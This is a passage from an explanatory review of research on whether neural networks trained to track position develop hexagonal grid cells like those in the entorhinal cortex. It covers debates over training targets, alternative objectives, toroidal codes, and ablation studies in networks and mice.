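Place cells in the hippocampus are less uniform than any of these targets. Their fields differ in width, many cells have several fields, and the population over-represents borders, landmarks and rewarded places. To imitate some of this variety, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the settings that had produced the best grids but gave the simulated place cells four fields each on average, with widths chosen at random between 6 cm and 1 metre. The networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grids.

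They attribute the loss to a violation of the theory's requirement that the similarity between two positions depend only on the displacement between them. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the fields were also wide. They averaged 53 cm, over four times the width that works best, and fields that wide would be unlikely to produce a lattice in this arena even if all the cells were alike. Still, if realistic place cells have a similar range of widths, the theory doesn't yet explain how grids arise in the brain.

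### What the researchers concluded

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that finding units in a trained network that resemble the brain's neurons doesn't show that the brain optimises the same objective, because different objectives can lead to the same solution. They also concluded that a network trained on the brain's true objective may still find a different solution from the brain's, since one objective can have several solutions.

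They also argued that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these networks without already knowing about them. The lattice appeared only under a combination of settings that researchers had chosen because it produced lattices. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result with a network is not very surprising, because networks have so many adjustable parameters.

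This is a good reason to discount the networks as evidence about why the brain has grid cells. It matters less to someone who wants to understand the network itself, because a network with a hexagonal code uses that code regardless of why the researchers chose its settings. But that person can't infer the code from the task, because networks trained on the same task with similar accuracy developed different internal maps.

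### The reply and the second round

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe three of the reply's main points. Sorscher and colleagues argued that the theory had already predicted which targets produce grids, so the sweep had found nothing that contradicted it. They also said that softmax targets reliably gave grids when the place cells were between 11 and 13 cm wide. Finally, they said that plain Gaussian targets could produce lattices too, and supplied new code for this.

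Part of the disagreement was about what the original papers had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the journal article by Sorscher and colleagues presents grids as a result of path integration and leaves the target out of its highlights, summary and introduction. The highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing. However, the "In brief" paragraph on the same page calls centre-surround outputs essential, and Sorscher and colleagues discuss the target at length in the body of the article. Someone who read only the summary might still not learn that the target matters.

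The rest of the exchange concerned new experiments.

**Sensitivity to width.** In the original sweep, which covered place cells from 8 to 20 cm wide, modest changes in width could remove the grids. Those networks had 1,024 hidden units, while the networks in the reply had 4,096. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the original sweep with 4,096 units and found the same sensitivity. The two results are compatible, since the reply covered only a small part of the range. The right width is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues treat 12 cm as ideal, but the methods table in the journal article lists 20 cm.

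**Gaussian targets.** The new code produced lattices, but they were square. It used an architecture like DeepMind's, including the 50 percent dropout in the layer after the LSTM. When Schaeffer and colleagues greatly reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network tracked position as well as before. Lowering the learning rate or replacing Adam with plain gradient descent had the same effect. The LSTM's recurrent units never showed a lattice. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that square grids emerge in an LSTM navigation network when the learning rate is relatively high.

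Schaeffer and colleagues also trained the simpler recurrent network on Gaussian place cells from 5 to 50 cm wide. By their reading of the theory, networks with a rectifier should form hexagons and networks with tanh should form squares. For most settings of the noise filter, neither kind scored higher than smooth noise. A Gaussian target can therefore produce a lattice, but apparently only in combination with training details unrelated to tracking position.

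According to the theory, preventing negative activity favours hexagonal maps over square ones. To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with either tanh or a rectifier, using the standard softmax target. The rectifier raised scores for six-fold symmetry, as expected, but raised those for four-fold symmetry even more. Individual networks contained both hexagonal and square units. The networks had trained 20 times as long as those in the journal article, so the squares were not just an early stage of learning.

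Some possible explanations come from the mathematics. The argument for hexagons treats a single unit, and extending it to many units requires that their maps be orthogonal, which roughly means that they do not overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that trained networks break this condition, because many units share nearly the same lattice and phase. The derivation also starts from units that already have fixed maps of space, whereas a recurrent network has to build its maps during training. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the pattern that is best in theory.

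These experiments show that the theory correctly rules out many targets and explains the spacing of the lattices that do form, but doesn't reliably predict whether a particular network will form one. Both groups' results also show that path integration alone isn't enough to produce a lattice, which agrees with the experiments of Tang and colleagues.

Newer models are also sensitive to the random seed. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, ten networks that differed only in their seed had an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19. The number of place-like units varied far less, with a mean of 299 and a standard deviation of 5. The number of grid-like units also depends heavily on the cutoff. One network had 58 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 542 at 0.1. Some of the apparent fragility of grids may therefore come from how researchers count them.

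### Tuning and the shape of the target

In *NeuroAI* (2023), a commentary on the journal article, Frey, Mathis and Mathis, who belonged to neither group, gave more weight to other questions than to the tuning. They praised Sorscher and colleagues for identifying the choices that lead to hexagons and for explaining how the trained network works, but listed the single grid spacing and the implausible learning method as problems still to solve.

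In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington consider the fine-tuning interesting but not fatal, because the brain could use the parameters that work. They see the mismatch between centre-surround targets and recorded place cells as a more serious threat, because more realistic targets usually produce no grids.

Sorscher and colleagues offer a partial answer in their discussion, where they describe the centre-surround shape as a property of the inputs to place cells. A place cell can't fire at a negative rate, so suppression in its input might not show in its firing. They also stress that the target is a device for finding networks that path-integrate, and that other outputs with the same pattern of similarity between positions would work equally well. Their account of the inputs makes the suppressed ring a testable prediction about the signals that reach place cells. Dorrell and Whittington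 agree that it could be an interesting prediction, but say there is currently no evidence for it.

The objection about the target is stronger than the one about tuning because the target would still need an explanation even if every network with a centre-surround target formed hexagons. Researchers have since looked for objectives that produce the lattice without a place-cell target.

### How a poor match can predict recordings well

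One result seemed to favour the trained networks despite these problems. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used networks of this kind to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex. Their method, neural regression, fits each recorded neuron's rate map with a weighted sum of a network's maps, as Sorscher and colleagues did for rats. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real maps. As a ceiling, they used the score from predicting one mouse's neurons from those of other mice, and their best networks came close to it.

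Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because in their own sweep such networks had few grid units, only one module and unrealistic place cells. They could not investigate directly because Nayebi and colleagues had not released their analysis code. They suggested that the score mainly reflects how many independent patterns a network's activity contains. A weighted sum of many different maps can approximate almost any smooth map, regardless of how the network produced them.

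To measure the number of patterns, they used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵣ λᵣ)² / Σᵣ λᵣ².

Each λᵣ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and n if it is spread equally over n components. For example, suppose the activity has six components with a total variance of 6:

| Variance of the six components | (Σλ)² | Σλ² | Participation ratio |
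|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 36 | 6 | 6 |

The last row describes an ideal grid module. If every unit's map is a sum of three waves and the units' phases cover the tile evenly, the activity has exactly six components of equal variance, a sine and a cosine for each wave. The participation ratio is therefore 6 whether the module has a hundred units or ten thousand. A regression on such a module has very few patterns to combine, no matter how well the module matches the brain's grid cells. Units with irregular maps add new patterns, so a less regular network can score higher.

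Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures that Nayebi and colleagues had used, with five random seeds for each, and compared the participation ratios with the published scores. Architectures with higher participation ratios, meaning higher-dimensional activity, had higher scores. This is only a correlation across five architectures that may differ in other ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it preliminary. The rat comparison in the journal article is consistent with it, since random maps not produced by any network scored about as well as another rat's neurons.

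Schaeffer and colleagues later cited similar relationships in other parts of the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner (2022) compared image-recognition networks with the visual cortex of macaques, and Tuckute and colleagues (2022) compared audio networks with brain scans of people listening to sounds. In both cases the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dimensionality. Schaeffer and colleagues also cited a more direct test by Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), who found that regression was poor at identifying the correct network when that network was among the candidates.

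## Which training objectives produce the full grid code

Networks trained to predict centre-surround place cells form one module instead of several, have no grid cells tuned to heading, and depend on a training target that does not match recorded place cells. Several groups have since instead set general requirements for a position code and searched for the code that best meets them. For example, they require that movements can update the code and that different places have different activity.

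### Codes that a movement can update

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turn path integration into an equation. If g(x) is the activity of all the units at position x, then

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x.

Each possible step Δx has its own matrix of connection strengths, W(Δx). This matrix has to be the same at every starting point, so that "one step north" is always the same operation.

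In one dimension, two units meet this requirement if their maps are a cosine and a sine of the same wavelength. Suppose the wavelength is 60 cm. A step of 10 cm is then a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees, and

cos(θ + 60°) = 0.5 cos θ − 0.87 sin θ,
sin(θ + 60°) = 0.87 cos θ + 0.5 sin θ.

The four coefficients are the entries of W. At position 0 the two activities are (1, 0), and W turns them into (0.5, 0.87), the correct activities at 10 cm. At 30 cm they are (−1, 0), and the same matrix gives (−0.5, −0.87), which is correct for 40 cm. A wave with a different wavelength needs its own pair of units, because the same 10 cm step changes its phase by a different angle.

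Dorrell and colleagues use representation theory, which describes operations by matrices, to show that in every solution each unit's map is a constant plus a sum of sines and cosines. A population of N units must contain fewer than N/2 different waves. Irregular maps contain many waves, so a small population cannot update them exactly.

This requirement alone allows random mixtures of a few waves. Dorrell and colleagues therefore also require that activity is never negative and that each unit's average squared activity is fixed, and they favor codes that make positions easy to tell apart.

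### A loss that concentrates on confusable positions

To measure how well a code separates positions, they use the loss

L = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′,

which adds up a contribution from every pair of positions. The exponential is close to 1 if the two positions have similar activity and close to 0 if their activity differs by much more than σ. The factor χ is small for positions closer together than a distance l, so neighbouring positions may have similar codes. The factor p(x) is larger for places the animal visits more often.

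The exponential matters because it makes the loss nonlinear. The table shows how much the loss falls when the activity for two positions moves apart by one more σ. The last column is for a loss that only rewards large squared distances.

| Distance between the two codes | Fall in the exponential | Rise in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5σ to 1.5σ | 0.56 | 2σ² |
| From 3σ to 4σ | 0.01 | 7σ² |

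The squared-distance loss decreases most when the code further separates positions that are already easy to distinguish, while the exponential loss decreases almost only when the code separates positions that are still easy to confuse. Dorrell and Whittington call losses like the squared-distance loss "functionally linear" and include the earlier place-cell objectives in this group.

### Why the best code has several modules

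As in the theory of Dordek and colleagues, a unit must keep its waves from going below zero, and adding other waves does this more efficiently than adding a constant. Dorrell and colleagues argue that the added waves should be harmonics, whose frequencies are whole-number combinations of the basic frequencies. The resulting map repeats on a lattice. The population can contain only a limited number of waves, so its units have to share them. Shifted copies of one map contain exactly the same waves, so the units form a module.

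Two factors in the loss, p and χ, make the lattice hexagonal. p favours higher frequencies, because waves much longer than the area the animal visits hardly change within it. χ favours lower ones, because very short waves mainly separate positions closer than l, which barely lowers the loss. The useful frequencies therefore form a ring-shaped band, and a hexagonal lattice of frequencies fits more points into this band than any other lattice. The argument is heuristic, but simulations with few units did produce a hexagonal module.

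Several modules arise because each unit needs harmonics to keep its activity positive, but the population as a whole also needs waves that are not harmonics of one another. If all its waves were harmonics, many positions would share a code, just as periods of 2, 4 and 6 distinguished only 12 positions in the first section's corridor. The best solution uses harmonics within each module and unrelated frequencies in different modules.

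In simulations with 64 units, a large σ gave one hexagonal module and smaller values gave more. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that σ could represent noise, or the smallest difference in activity that the rest of the brain can detect. Without an independent measurement of σ, the theory explains why there can be several modules but cannot predict how many a rat should have.

The theory does predict that the lattices of different modules should be rotated relative to one another by a small angle, usually about 4 degrees, because aligned lattices have more overlapping frequencies. It also offers an explanation for why only some modules changed when Stensola and colleagues shortened one side of a box from 150 to 100 cm. In a rectangular box, the best waves fit a whole number of times along each wall. A wave 50 cm long fits three times into 150 cm and twice into 100 cm, so it can stay the same,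 while most other waves have to change.

Dorrell and colleagues checked both predictions against recordings published ten years earlier, and they call the analysis of angles rudimentary. Dorrell and Whittington say that measurements by Lykken and colleagues in 2025 also match the small angles. This is stronger support because the measurements came after the prediction.

### Equal steps in every direction

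Another group of models requires conformal isometry, meaning that equal small steps in space produce equal steps in neural activity:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖,

with the same s at every position and in every direction. The distance between two activity patterns then indicates how far apart two nearby places are.

Xu, Gao and colleagues built this property into a recurrent network in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023). Before each update, the network divides the velocity input by the strength of its response to movement in that direction, so a small step changes the activity by the same amount in every direction. The training target was a set of place cells with plain bell-shaped firing fields, 7 cm wide, in a box one metre wide.

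In the 11,000-network sweep, plain bell-shaped targets produced no grid units. With the normalisation, 82 to 88 percent of units had grid scores above 0.37, and the average score was about 0.87. Smooth noise can pass a cutoff of 0.37, but the average is far above the 0.18 that Xu and colleagues list for DeepMind's network. Without the normalisation, the maps were striped or otherwise not hexagonal. The network also had several spacings, but Xu and colleagues built these in by dividing the units into blocks beforehand and normalising each block separately.

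In their theoretical argument, each block's code repeats on a lattice because activity is bounded and steps must add up consistently. They argue that conformal isometry makes the two shortest repeats equally long, leaving only square and hexagonal lattices. They then choose the hexagonal lattice because it fits more waves below a given frequency. But equal repeats also allow the diamond-shaped lattices between a square and a hexagon, so the argument needs a further assumption.

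A direct calculation shows how isometry can favour hexagons over squares. Suppose that a module contains a few equally strong waves of wavelength λ and that its units' phases cover the tile evenly. When the animal moves a distance r in direction φ, a wave pointing in direction θⱼ advances by uⱼ = z cos(φ − θⱼ), where z = 2πr/λ. The squared change in the population's activity is proportional to

D² = Σⱼ 2(1 − cos uⱼ) = Σⱼ (uⱼ² − uⱼ⁴/12 + uⱼ⁶/360 − …).

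For two perpendicular waves, this gives

D² = z² − (3 + cos 4φ) z⁴/48 + …,

and for three waves 60 degrees apart,

D² = 3z²/2 − 3z⁴/32 + …

With two waves, the change is the same in every direction only up to the second power of the step size, because the z⁴ term depends on φ. With three waves, the parts of the z⁴ term that depend on φ cancel, so direction first affects the change in the z⁶ term.

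The next table uses the exact cosines. It gives the percentage by which the distance moved in activity space differs between the most and least sensitive directions.

| Step length | Two perpendicular waves | Three waves 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
| λ/8 | 1.3% | 0.007% |
| λ/4 | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| λ/2 | 27% | 2.3% |

Both patterns satisfy the definition for very small steps, so strict conformal isometry cannot explain why the lattice is hexagonal. Conformal isometry favours hexagons only if the objective also covers steps that are a sizeable fraction of the wavelength.

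The calculation also assumes evenly spread phases. In *Hexagons all the way down*, Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) build grid cells from plane waves and adjust the phases within one module to make the map as close to conformally isometric as possible.

This approach does not need path integration to produce hexagons either. In a model by Pettersen and colleagues, which Dorrell and Whittington analyse, the loss compares distances between positions with distances between their activity vectors, and gives nearby positions the most weight. When the activity vectors are non-negative and have fixed length, and the sum of the activities is penalised, the best maps are hexagonal.

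Dorrell and Whittington show that this loss selects waves much as a centre-surround target does. A wave much longer than the weighted range barely changes within it, while a very short wave gives neighbouring positions very different activity. The loss is therefore lowest for waves of intermediate length. The loss avoids the implausible place cells, but the researcher still sets the lattice spacing by choosing the range. It is also unclear why a penalty on the sum of the activities produces hexagons while a penalty on their squares does not.

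### Learning from movements without a readout

*Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these requirements in a recurrent network. The network's only input is velocity, and it has no readout of position. At each step the velocity determines the matrix of recurrent connections, as in W(Δx). The network then sets negative activities to zero and rescales the activity vector to length 1.

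The method is self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from relationships within the data instead of from a target output. Schaeffer and colleagues draw a random sequence of velocities and shuffle it into many different orders. A walk of two steps east and one step north ends in the same place whatever the order, but the routes differ along the way. By adding up the velocities, the training program can tell when two walks have reached the same place. The loss has four parts:

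- **Separation** penalises similar activity at different positions, using the exponential form introduced by Dorrell and colleagues.
- **Invariance** penalises different activity at the same position, so the network has to reach the same state by every route.
- **Capacity** discourages the network from spreading its activity over more of the available range than it needs.
- **Conformal isometry** penalises small steps of equal length that change the activity by different amounts.

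The invariance term requires path integration, because the network can reach the same state by every route to a position only if it adds up its movements correctly. The capacity term opposes the separation term, which would otherwise push the states for all positions as far apart as possible.

The trained networks developed several modules of grid units, with aligned lattices within each module. Nobody had divided the units into modules beforehand or specified the shape of a place cell. Dorrell and Whittington know of only one other model in which several modules of shifted lattices arise as the best solution, their own earlier model with Latham. Both models use the same exponential separation loss, so the newer one is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier one.

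### What each requirement contributes

Dorrell and Whittington compared four versions of the problem to separate the effects of the loss and the update equation. The loss was either linear or exponential, and the code either had to satisfy the update equation or did not. All four versions had non-negative activity of fixed length and fewer units than positions to distinguish.

| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
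|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregularly placed fields | Several modules of grid cells |

A linear decoder cannot fully use a code that marks positions by combinations of active cells, because recognising a combination means responding only when certain cells are active together. The nonlinear loss rewards such combinations. Without path integration, the best combinations come from irregular fields. With the update equation, the fields instead form lattices shared by all the units in a module.

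When there are more units than positions to distinguish, all four versions produce place cells. A place code then has enough cells to resolve every position, and it is easy to update. On this account, grid cells are the best code only when neurons are scarce. This fits the first section's estimate that covering a rat's range with single-field place cells would take billions of neurons. It also suggests that a large artificial network trained in a small box may not need a grid code.

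The comparison helps explain why models without path integration produce misaligned lattices. As in Redman and colleagues' simulations, differences between lattices help tell the tiles apart, so rotating or rescaling some lattices makes the code more informative. Dorrell and Whittington therefore call grid cells an efficient code for position but not the most efficient one.

The encoding problem produces two groups of lattices, oriented 30 degrees apart. Each group uses three waves, making six in total, spread evenly over all directions. In a path-integrating code, every additional wave needs its own pair of dimensions in the activity and its own rotation at each step. If all the lattices are shifted copies of one another, the three basic waves and their harmonics are enough for the whole module. Alignment between lattices is therefore better evidence of path integration than the hexagonal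 shape of individual maps.

### Deriving the torus and the lattice from the task

Two further theories are attempts to derive the code from the structure of movement instead of optimising a loss. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives two independent arguments for why a position code should have the shape of a torus, the shape that Gardner and colleagues found in the joint activity of a module.

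The first argument uses path integration. Steps can be reversed, and the order in which they are taken doesn't affect the final position, so the operations that update the code must have the same properties. If the activity also varies continuously and stays within bounds, a theorem about such operations shows that the only possible shapes are circles, tori and their higher-dimensional versions. For movement in two dimensions, the shape is an ordinary torus.

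The second argument uses distance. A faithful map of a flat floor should be a surface without intrinsic curvature. If K is the curvature at each point of a closed surface M, the Gauss–Bonnet theorem states that

∫ K dA = 2πχ(M),

where χ(M) is the Euler characteristic, a whole number that depends only on the surface's overall shape. Zero curvature makes χ(M) zero, which leaves the torus and the Klein bottle. The Klein bottle has no consistent left and right, so only the torus remains.

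Both arguments assume that the set of activity patterns has no edge. They do not apply to place cells in a walled box, which can represent every position with a set of patterns whose edge corresponds to the walls. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and apply their conclusion only to codes that work as if space had no boundary.

They also tested whether a torus is enough to produce hexagonal maps. They built a feedforward network that converts each position to a point on a torus and then to the activity of 32 non-negative units. Training encouraged conformal isometry and a chosen torus size, which they defined from the average activity vector. The maps were diffuse for small tori, hexagonal for intermediate ones and nearly square for large ones. A torus with approximately equal local steps therefore does not guarantee hexagons, which agrees with the calculation above for very small steps.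 It is still unknown why intermediate sizes produce hexagons.

Rebecca and colleagues, following related work by Waniek, derive the lattice from sequences of active cells. They require that the current cell and the direction of movement determine which cell is active next, and that each pair of successive cells indicate only one direction. They also assume that firing fields have the same shape, that each is surrounded symmetrically by as many others as possible, and that the number of cells is finite. Equal round fields on a plane can have at most six neighbours, so the code needs at least seven cells, one for the central field and one for each neighbour.

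Seven cells are enough for a step in each of the six directions to lead to a different cell. If the cells are numbered 0 to 6, a step east can add 1 to the active cell's number, a step northwest 2 and a step northeast 3, with 7 subtracted from any result above 6. Steps in the opposite directions subtract the same amounts, with 7 added to any result below 0. The six neighbours of cell 0 are cells 1 to 6. Each cell's fields form a hexagonal lattice whose spacing is √7, or about 2.65, times the width of a field. Rebecca and colleagues measured an average ratio of spacing to field width of 2.39 in 25 grid cells recorded from mice.

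Some of the hexagonal symmetry in the proof comes from its assumptions about how the fields fit together. The result also depends on using as few cells as possible, because some arrangements of eight cells give other lattices. Dorrell and Whittington object that the theory divides space into discrete patches and does not easily explain several modules. A reviewer of their article thought that this misrepresented the proof. In their published reply, they agreed that the neurons need not be binary, but maintained that only where a neuron is active matters in the proof.

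### What remains disputed

Researchers do not agree on which requirements are necessary. Dorrell and colleagues propose that the minimum is a code that can be updated, separates positions well, and has limited, non-negative activity. But Xu, Gao and colleagues obtained hexagons with tanh units, whose activity can be negative, although they did not allow negative readout connections. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that the exact requirements are unclear, especially for standard recurrent networks.

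An exact update equation may also be too strict. Redman and colleagues found that cells within a real module differ slightly in spacing and orientation, which the equation does not predict. When a reviewer raised this, Dorrell and Whittington suggested that a theory allowing a small error in path integration might reproduce the variation. The reviewer also suggested that if path integration and efficiency explain only one module, the others may serve a different purpose. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they know of no such theory. They agreed with the reviewers that they had overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration.

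A second dispute is whether researchers chose their losses to produce grid cells. One reviewer argued that the conclusion is biased when researchers adjust a model until grid cells appear and also use it to infer what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington responded that nearly every theory has parameters to fit, and that researchers should report the range in which a model works.

This criticism applies less to the newer objectives than to a centre-surround target, because each term can be justified without reference to lattices. It still applies in part, because researchers developed these objectives when the properties of grid cells were already well known, and they choose the length scales, the strength of each penalty and the value of σ. Predictions about new measurements, such as the small angles between modules, are therefore better evidence for these theories than another hexagonal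 map.

None of the models reproduces the heading-tuned conjunctive cells. In the models with an update matrix W(Δx), no unit can be tuned to heading, because movement changes the connections between units and each unit's activity depends only on position. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that a biological circuit could achieve the same effect by using movement signals to switch groups of neurons on and off, but nobody has yet trained such a model to produce all four properties of the grid code. Units in standard recurrent networks do receive velocity as input and could become conjunctive cells, but the networks that researchers have analysed integrate movement with band cells instead.

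## What grid units do when they are removed

A rate map shows that a unit's activity varies with position, but not that the network uses the unit to estimate position. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they set the activity of chosen units to zero, run the trained network on new walks and measure how much its position error grows. Removing any large group of units does some damage, so a fair test compares this error with the error after removing the same number of randomly chosen units.

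In the attractor model, grid cells both store the animal's position and update it as the animal moves, so a network that works the same way should lose track of its position if its grid units are removed.

### Tracking position without grid units

However, Dorrell and Whittington summarise Schøyen and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells are responsible for path integration*, as showing that the network can path-integrate without its grid units. In their summary, band cells, which are active in parallel stripes, seem to perform the path integration. Pettersen and colleagues found the same in their own networks.

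The paper's title also refers to coherent remapping. Remapping is the change in a cell's map when the animal enters a different room. It is coherent if the cells' maps change together, so that cells with neighbouring phases in one room still have neighbouring phases in the next. This suits an integrator because the connections that pass activity from one cell to its neighbour then work in every room.

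Redman, Acosta and colleagues obtained a less clear-cut result in *Not so griddy* (2024). They trained five recurrent networks on centre-surround place cells and removed the units with the highest grid, border or band scores. There was no standard band score, so they devised one. For comparison, they also removed ten random sets of units from each network. Removing any of the three types, including grid units, raised error significantly more than removing random units.

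The two results may be compatible, because the experimenters measured error at the network's output. A network can give the wrong position because it has added up its movements incorrectly, or because the readout can no longer decode a correct internal estimate. Errors in adding up movements should start small and grow with the length of the walk, while a damaged readout should cause large errors from the first steps. A single error averaged over whole walks cannot separate the two causes. The groups of units also overlap, since even the units with the highest band scores in these networks had some grid structure in their maps.

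### Tracing the velocity signal

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, examined how information passes between the groups. Their analysis had three steps:

1. They sorted the units of a trained network into types, such as band and grid cells, by their receptive fields.
2. They pruned the connections between groups. Pruning is more specific than removing units, because both groups stay active and lose only one route of communication. If a network fails when one group stops receiving signals from another, the computation depends on that route.
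3. They analysed the activity within each group as a possible attractor network.

The velocity signal went first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then performed path integration together, and the grid cells passed the location to the output. This order would explain why removing grid cells increases the output error even if band cells do most of the integrating.

Chu and colleagues write that the band cells and grid cells coordinate to integrate, whereas Dorrell and Whittington, citing the same work, describe the band cells as the integrators and the grid cells as a pattern generated from them. Both groups of researchers reject the idea that grid cells are the main integrators in these networks.

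### How stripes split the problem

A band cell tracks position along one direction only. If its stripes are a distance λ apart and e is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to them, a step Δx changes the cell's phase by

Δφ = 360° × (Δx · e) / λ.

The dot product Δx · e is the part of the step that points along e. The change in phase doesn't depend on where the animal is or how far it has moved perpendicular to e. A ring of cells with evenly spaced phases can therefore track φ the way a ring attractor tracks heading, with velocity along e replacing turning speed.

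Two rings with different directions are enough to determine the animal's position within one tile of the lattice. The next table uses stripes 60 cm apart and starts at a point where all the phases are zero.

| Movement | Phase at 0° | Phase at 120° | Phase at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm east | 180° | −90° | 90° |
| 30 cm north | 0° | 156° | 156° |
| Both, in either order | 180° | 66° | 246° |

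The last column is always the sum of the other two, so the third set of stripes in a hexagonal pattern doesn't need a separate ring.

Using a separate ring for each phase also saves units. If 20 units can hold one phase accurately enough, two rings need 20 + 20 = 40 units, while a sheet with a unit for every combination of the two phases needs 20 × 20 = 400. These counts leave out the mechanism for moving the activity, which both designs also need.

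A hexagonal map is then easy to produce. The crests of the 0° and 120° stripes cross at the corners of a hexagonal lattice, the same lattice that three 60 cm waves formed in the pattern-formation theory. A unit that receives input from both rings and is active only when both are near a crest has a grid cell's map, even if it never receives a velocity signal. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the grid units to the training target, because hexagonal patterns lower the loss whether or not integration requires them.

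Two independent angles define a position on a torus, and each ring represents one angle, so the combined activity of the two rings forms a torus. The toroidal barcode that Sorscher and colleagues found in their trained network therefore fits a pair of one-dimensional attractors as well as a two-dimensional sheet of grid units. Researchers have to intervene on the units or connections to tell these designs apart.

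Inspired by the trained network, Chu and colleagues built a circuit model in which band cells form one-dimensional attractors upstream of the grid cells. They also propose this circuit as a model of the brain.

### Networks that track two agents

Redman and colleagues had trained their networks for a different comparison, between tracking one agent and tracking two at once. The two-agent network receives the speed and direction of both agents. The activity of each simulated place cell in its target is the sum of the cell's responses to the two agents. To decode the positions, the researchers took the most active output units, divided their place-field centres into two clusters and used the middle of each cluster as the estimate of one agent's position. They also reduced weight decay by a factor of 100 because they expected the harder task to need more of the recurrent connections' capacity.

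The networks learned the task, but less accurately than networks with one agent. The error was below 10 cm, the threshold for success in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep, in nearly half of 5,000 test walks.

Tracking a second agent changed the units considerably, lowering their grid scores and raising their border and band scores. Many of the units with the highest grid scores had honeycomb-like maps instead of separate spots at the corners of a lattice. Other units responded to the position of one agent relative to the other, often most strongly when the two were close.

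Redman and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. A two-agent network has half as many units per agent, but single-agent networks of half the size did not develop similar maps. Ordinary rate maps of a two-agent network plot activity against one agent's position and average over the other's, which might blur a lattice, but the maps hardly changed when the researchers removed the other agent. The weaker weight decay did not explain the main trend either, since two-agent networks trained with stronger decay also had lower grid scores and higher border scores than single-agent networks.

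Removing the best grid, border or band units harmed the two-agent networks less than the single-agent networks. Of these three types, the two-agent networks were sensitive mainly to the loss of border and band units. Removing the units most informative about the agents' relative position did more damage than removing any other group. The researchers had predicted that these units would matter, because two agents are hardest to tell apart when they are close together.

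A network trained to track one agent had an error of about one metre when it had to track two. Further training helped only if it could change the recurrent connections. A network trained on two agents could track a single agent to within 10 cm without further training, so a weaker grid code was good enough for this.

Redman and colleagues found a toroidal barcode in the single-agent networks but no clear one in the two-agent networks, and they interpret this as a sign that the two-agent networks lack the same attractor. The missing torus is weaker evidence than it seems, because two agents on a flat floor have four coordinates between them. Even if the network kept each agent's position on its own torus, the joint activity would have four dimensions, and its barcode would differ from that of an ordinary torus. A second analysis compared how the networks' activity changes over time. Networks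 trained on the same task were more similar to one another than to networks trained on the other task, which supports the conclusion that the mechanism changed.

### Spatial units in networks that do not navigate

A unit can be tuned to space even if its network's task does not involve navigation. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, showed this with networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory room and collected images from 289 locations, facing 24 directions at each. They fed the images to several vision networks and classified the units by the criteria neuroscientists use for place, head-direction and border cells, but did not look for grid cells.

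Many units met these criteria, and many were tuned to both place and direction. Linear decoders could also estimate the viewer's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activity, even at locations they had not been fitted on. The decoders did much better than guessing even when the vision network was untrained, with random weights. This makes sense because nearby viewpoints give similar images, so a unit that responds to some feature of an image will tend to respond in a connected region of the room.

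Luo and colleagues then excluded the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted new decoders to the remaining ones. The error hardly changed even when they excluded a large share of units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original decoders raised the error more, but decoding still worked after many were excluded, so the information was spread widely across the network.

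The removal test by Luo and colleagues doesn't support their broad conclusion that the familiar cell types may be superfluous to spatial cognition. They fitted a new decoder after every exclusion, and each new decoder could use different units. The test therefore shows whether the remaining units also contain information about position, but not which units a network relies on. The vision networks also don't produce their own position estimate, so there was none for an exclusion to disturb. The editors of eLife, which published the study, rated the direct evidence for its conclusion as incomplete. The experiment is still a good reason not to infer a unit's function from its map alone, since place-like and border-like maps appeared in networks with random weights.

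### Disrupting grid cells in mice

Evidence from animals suggests that damage to the grid system impairs path integration. Lesions of the whole medial entorhinal cortex impair it, but they destroy many kinds of cell. In *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) instead removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, from a region that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the firing of grid cells but did not affect other spatially tuned cells there or in the hippocampus. The mice were worse at path integration, which Gill and colleagues attribute to the disrupted grid cells.

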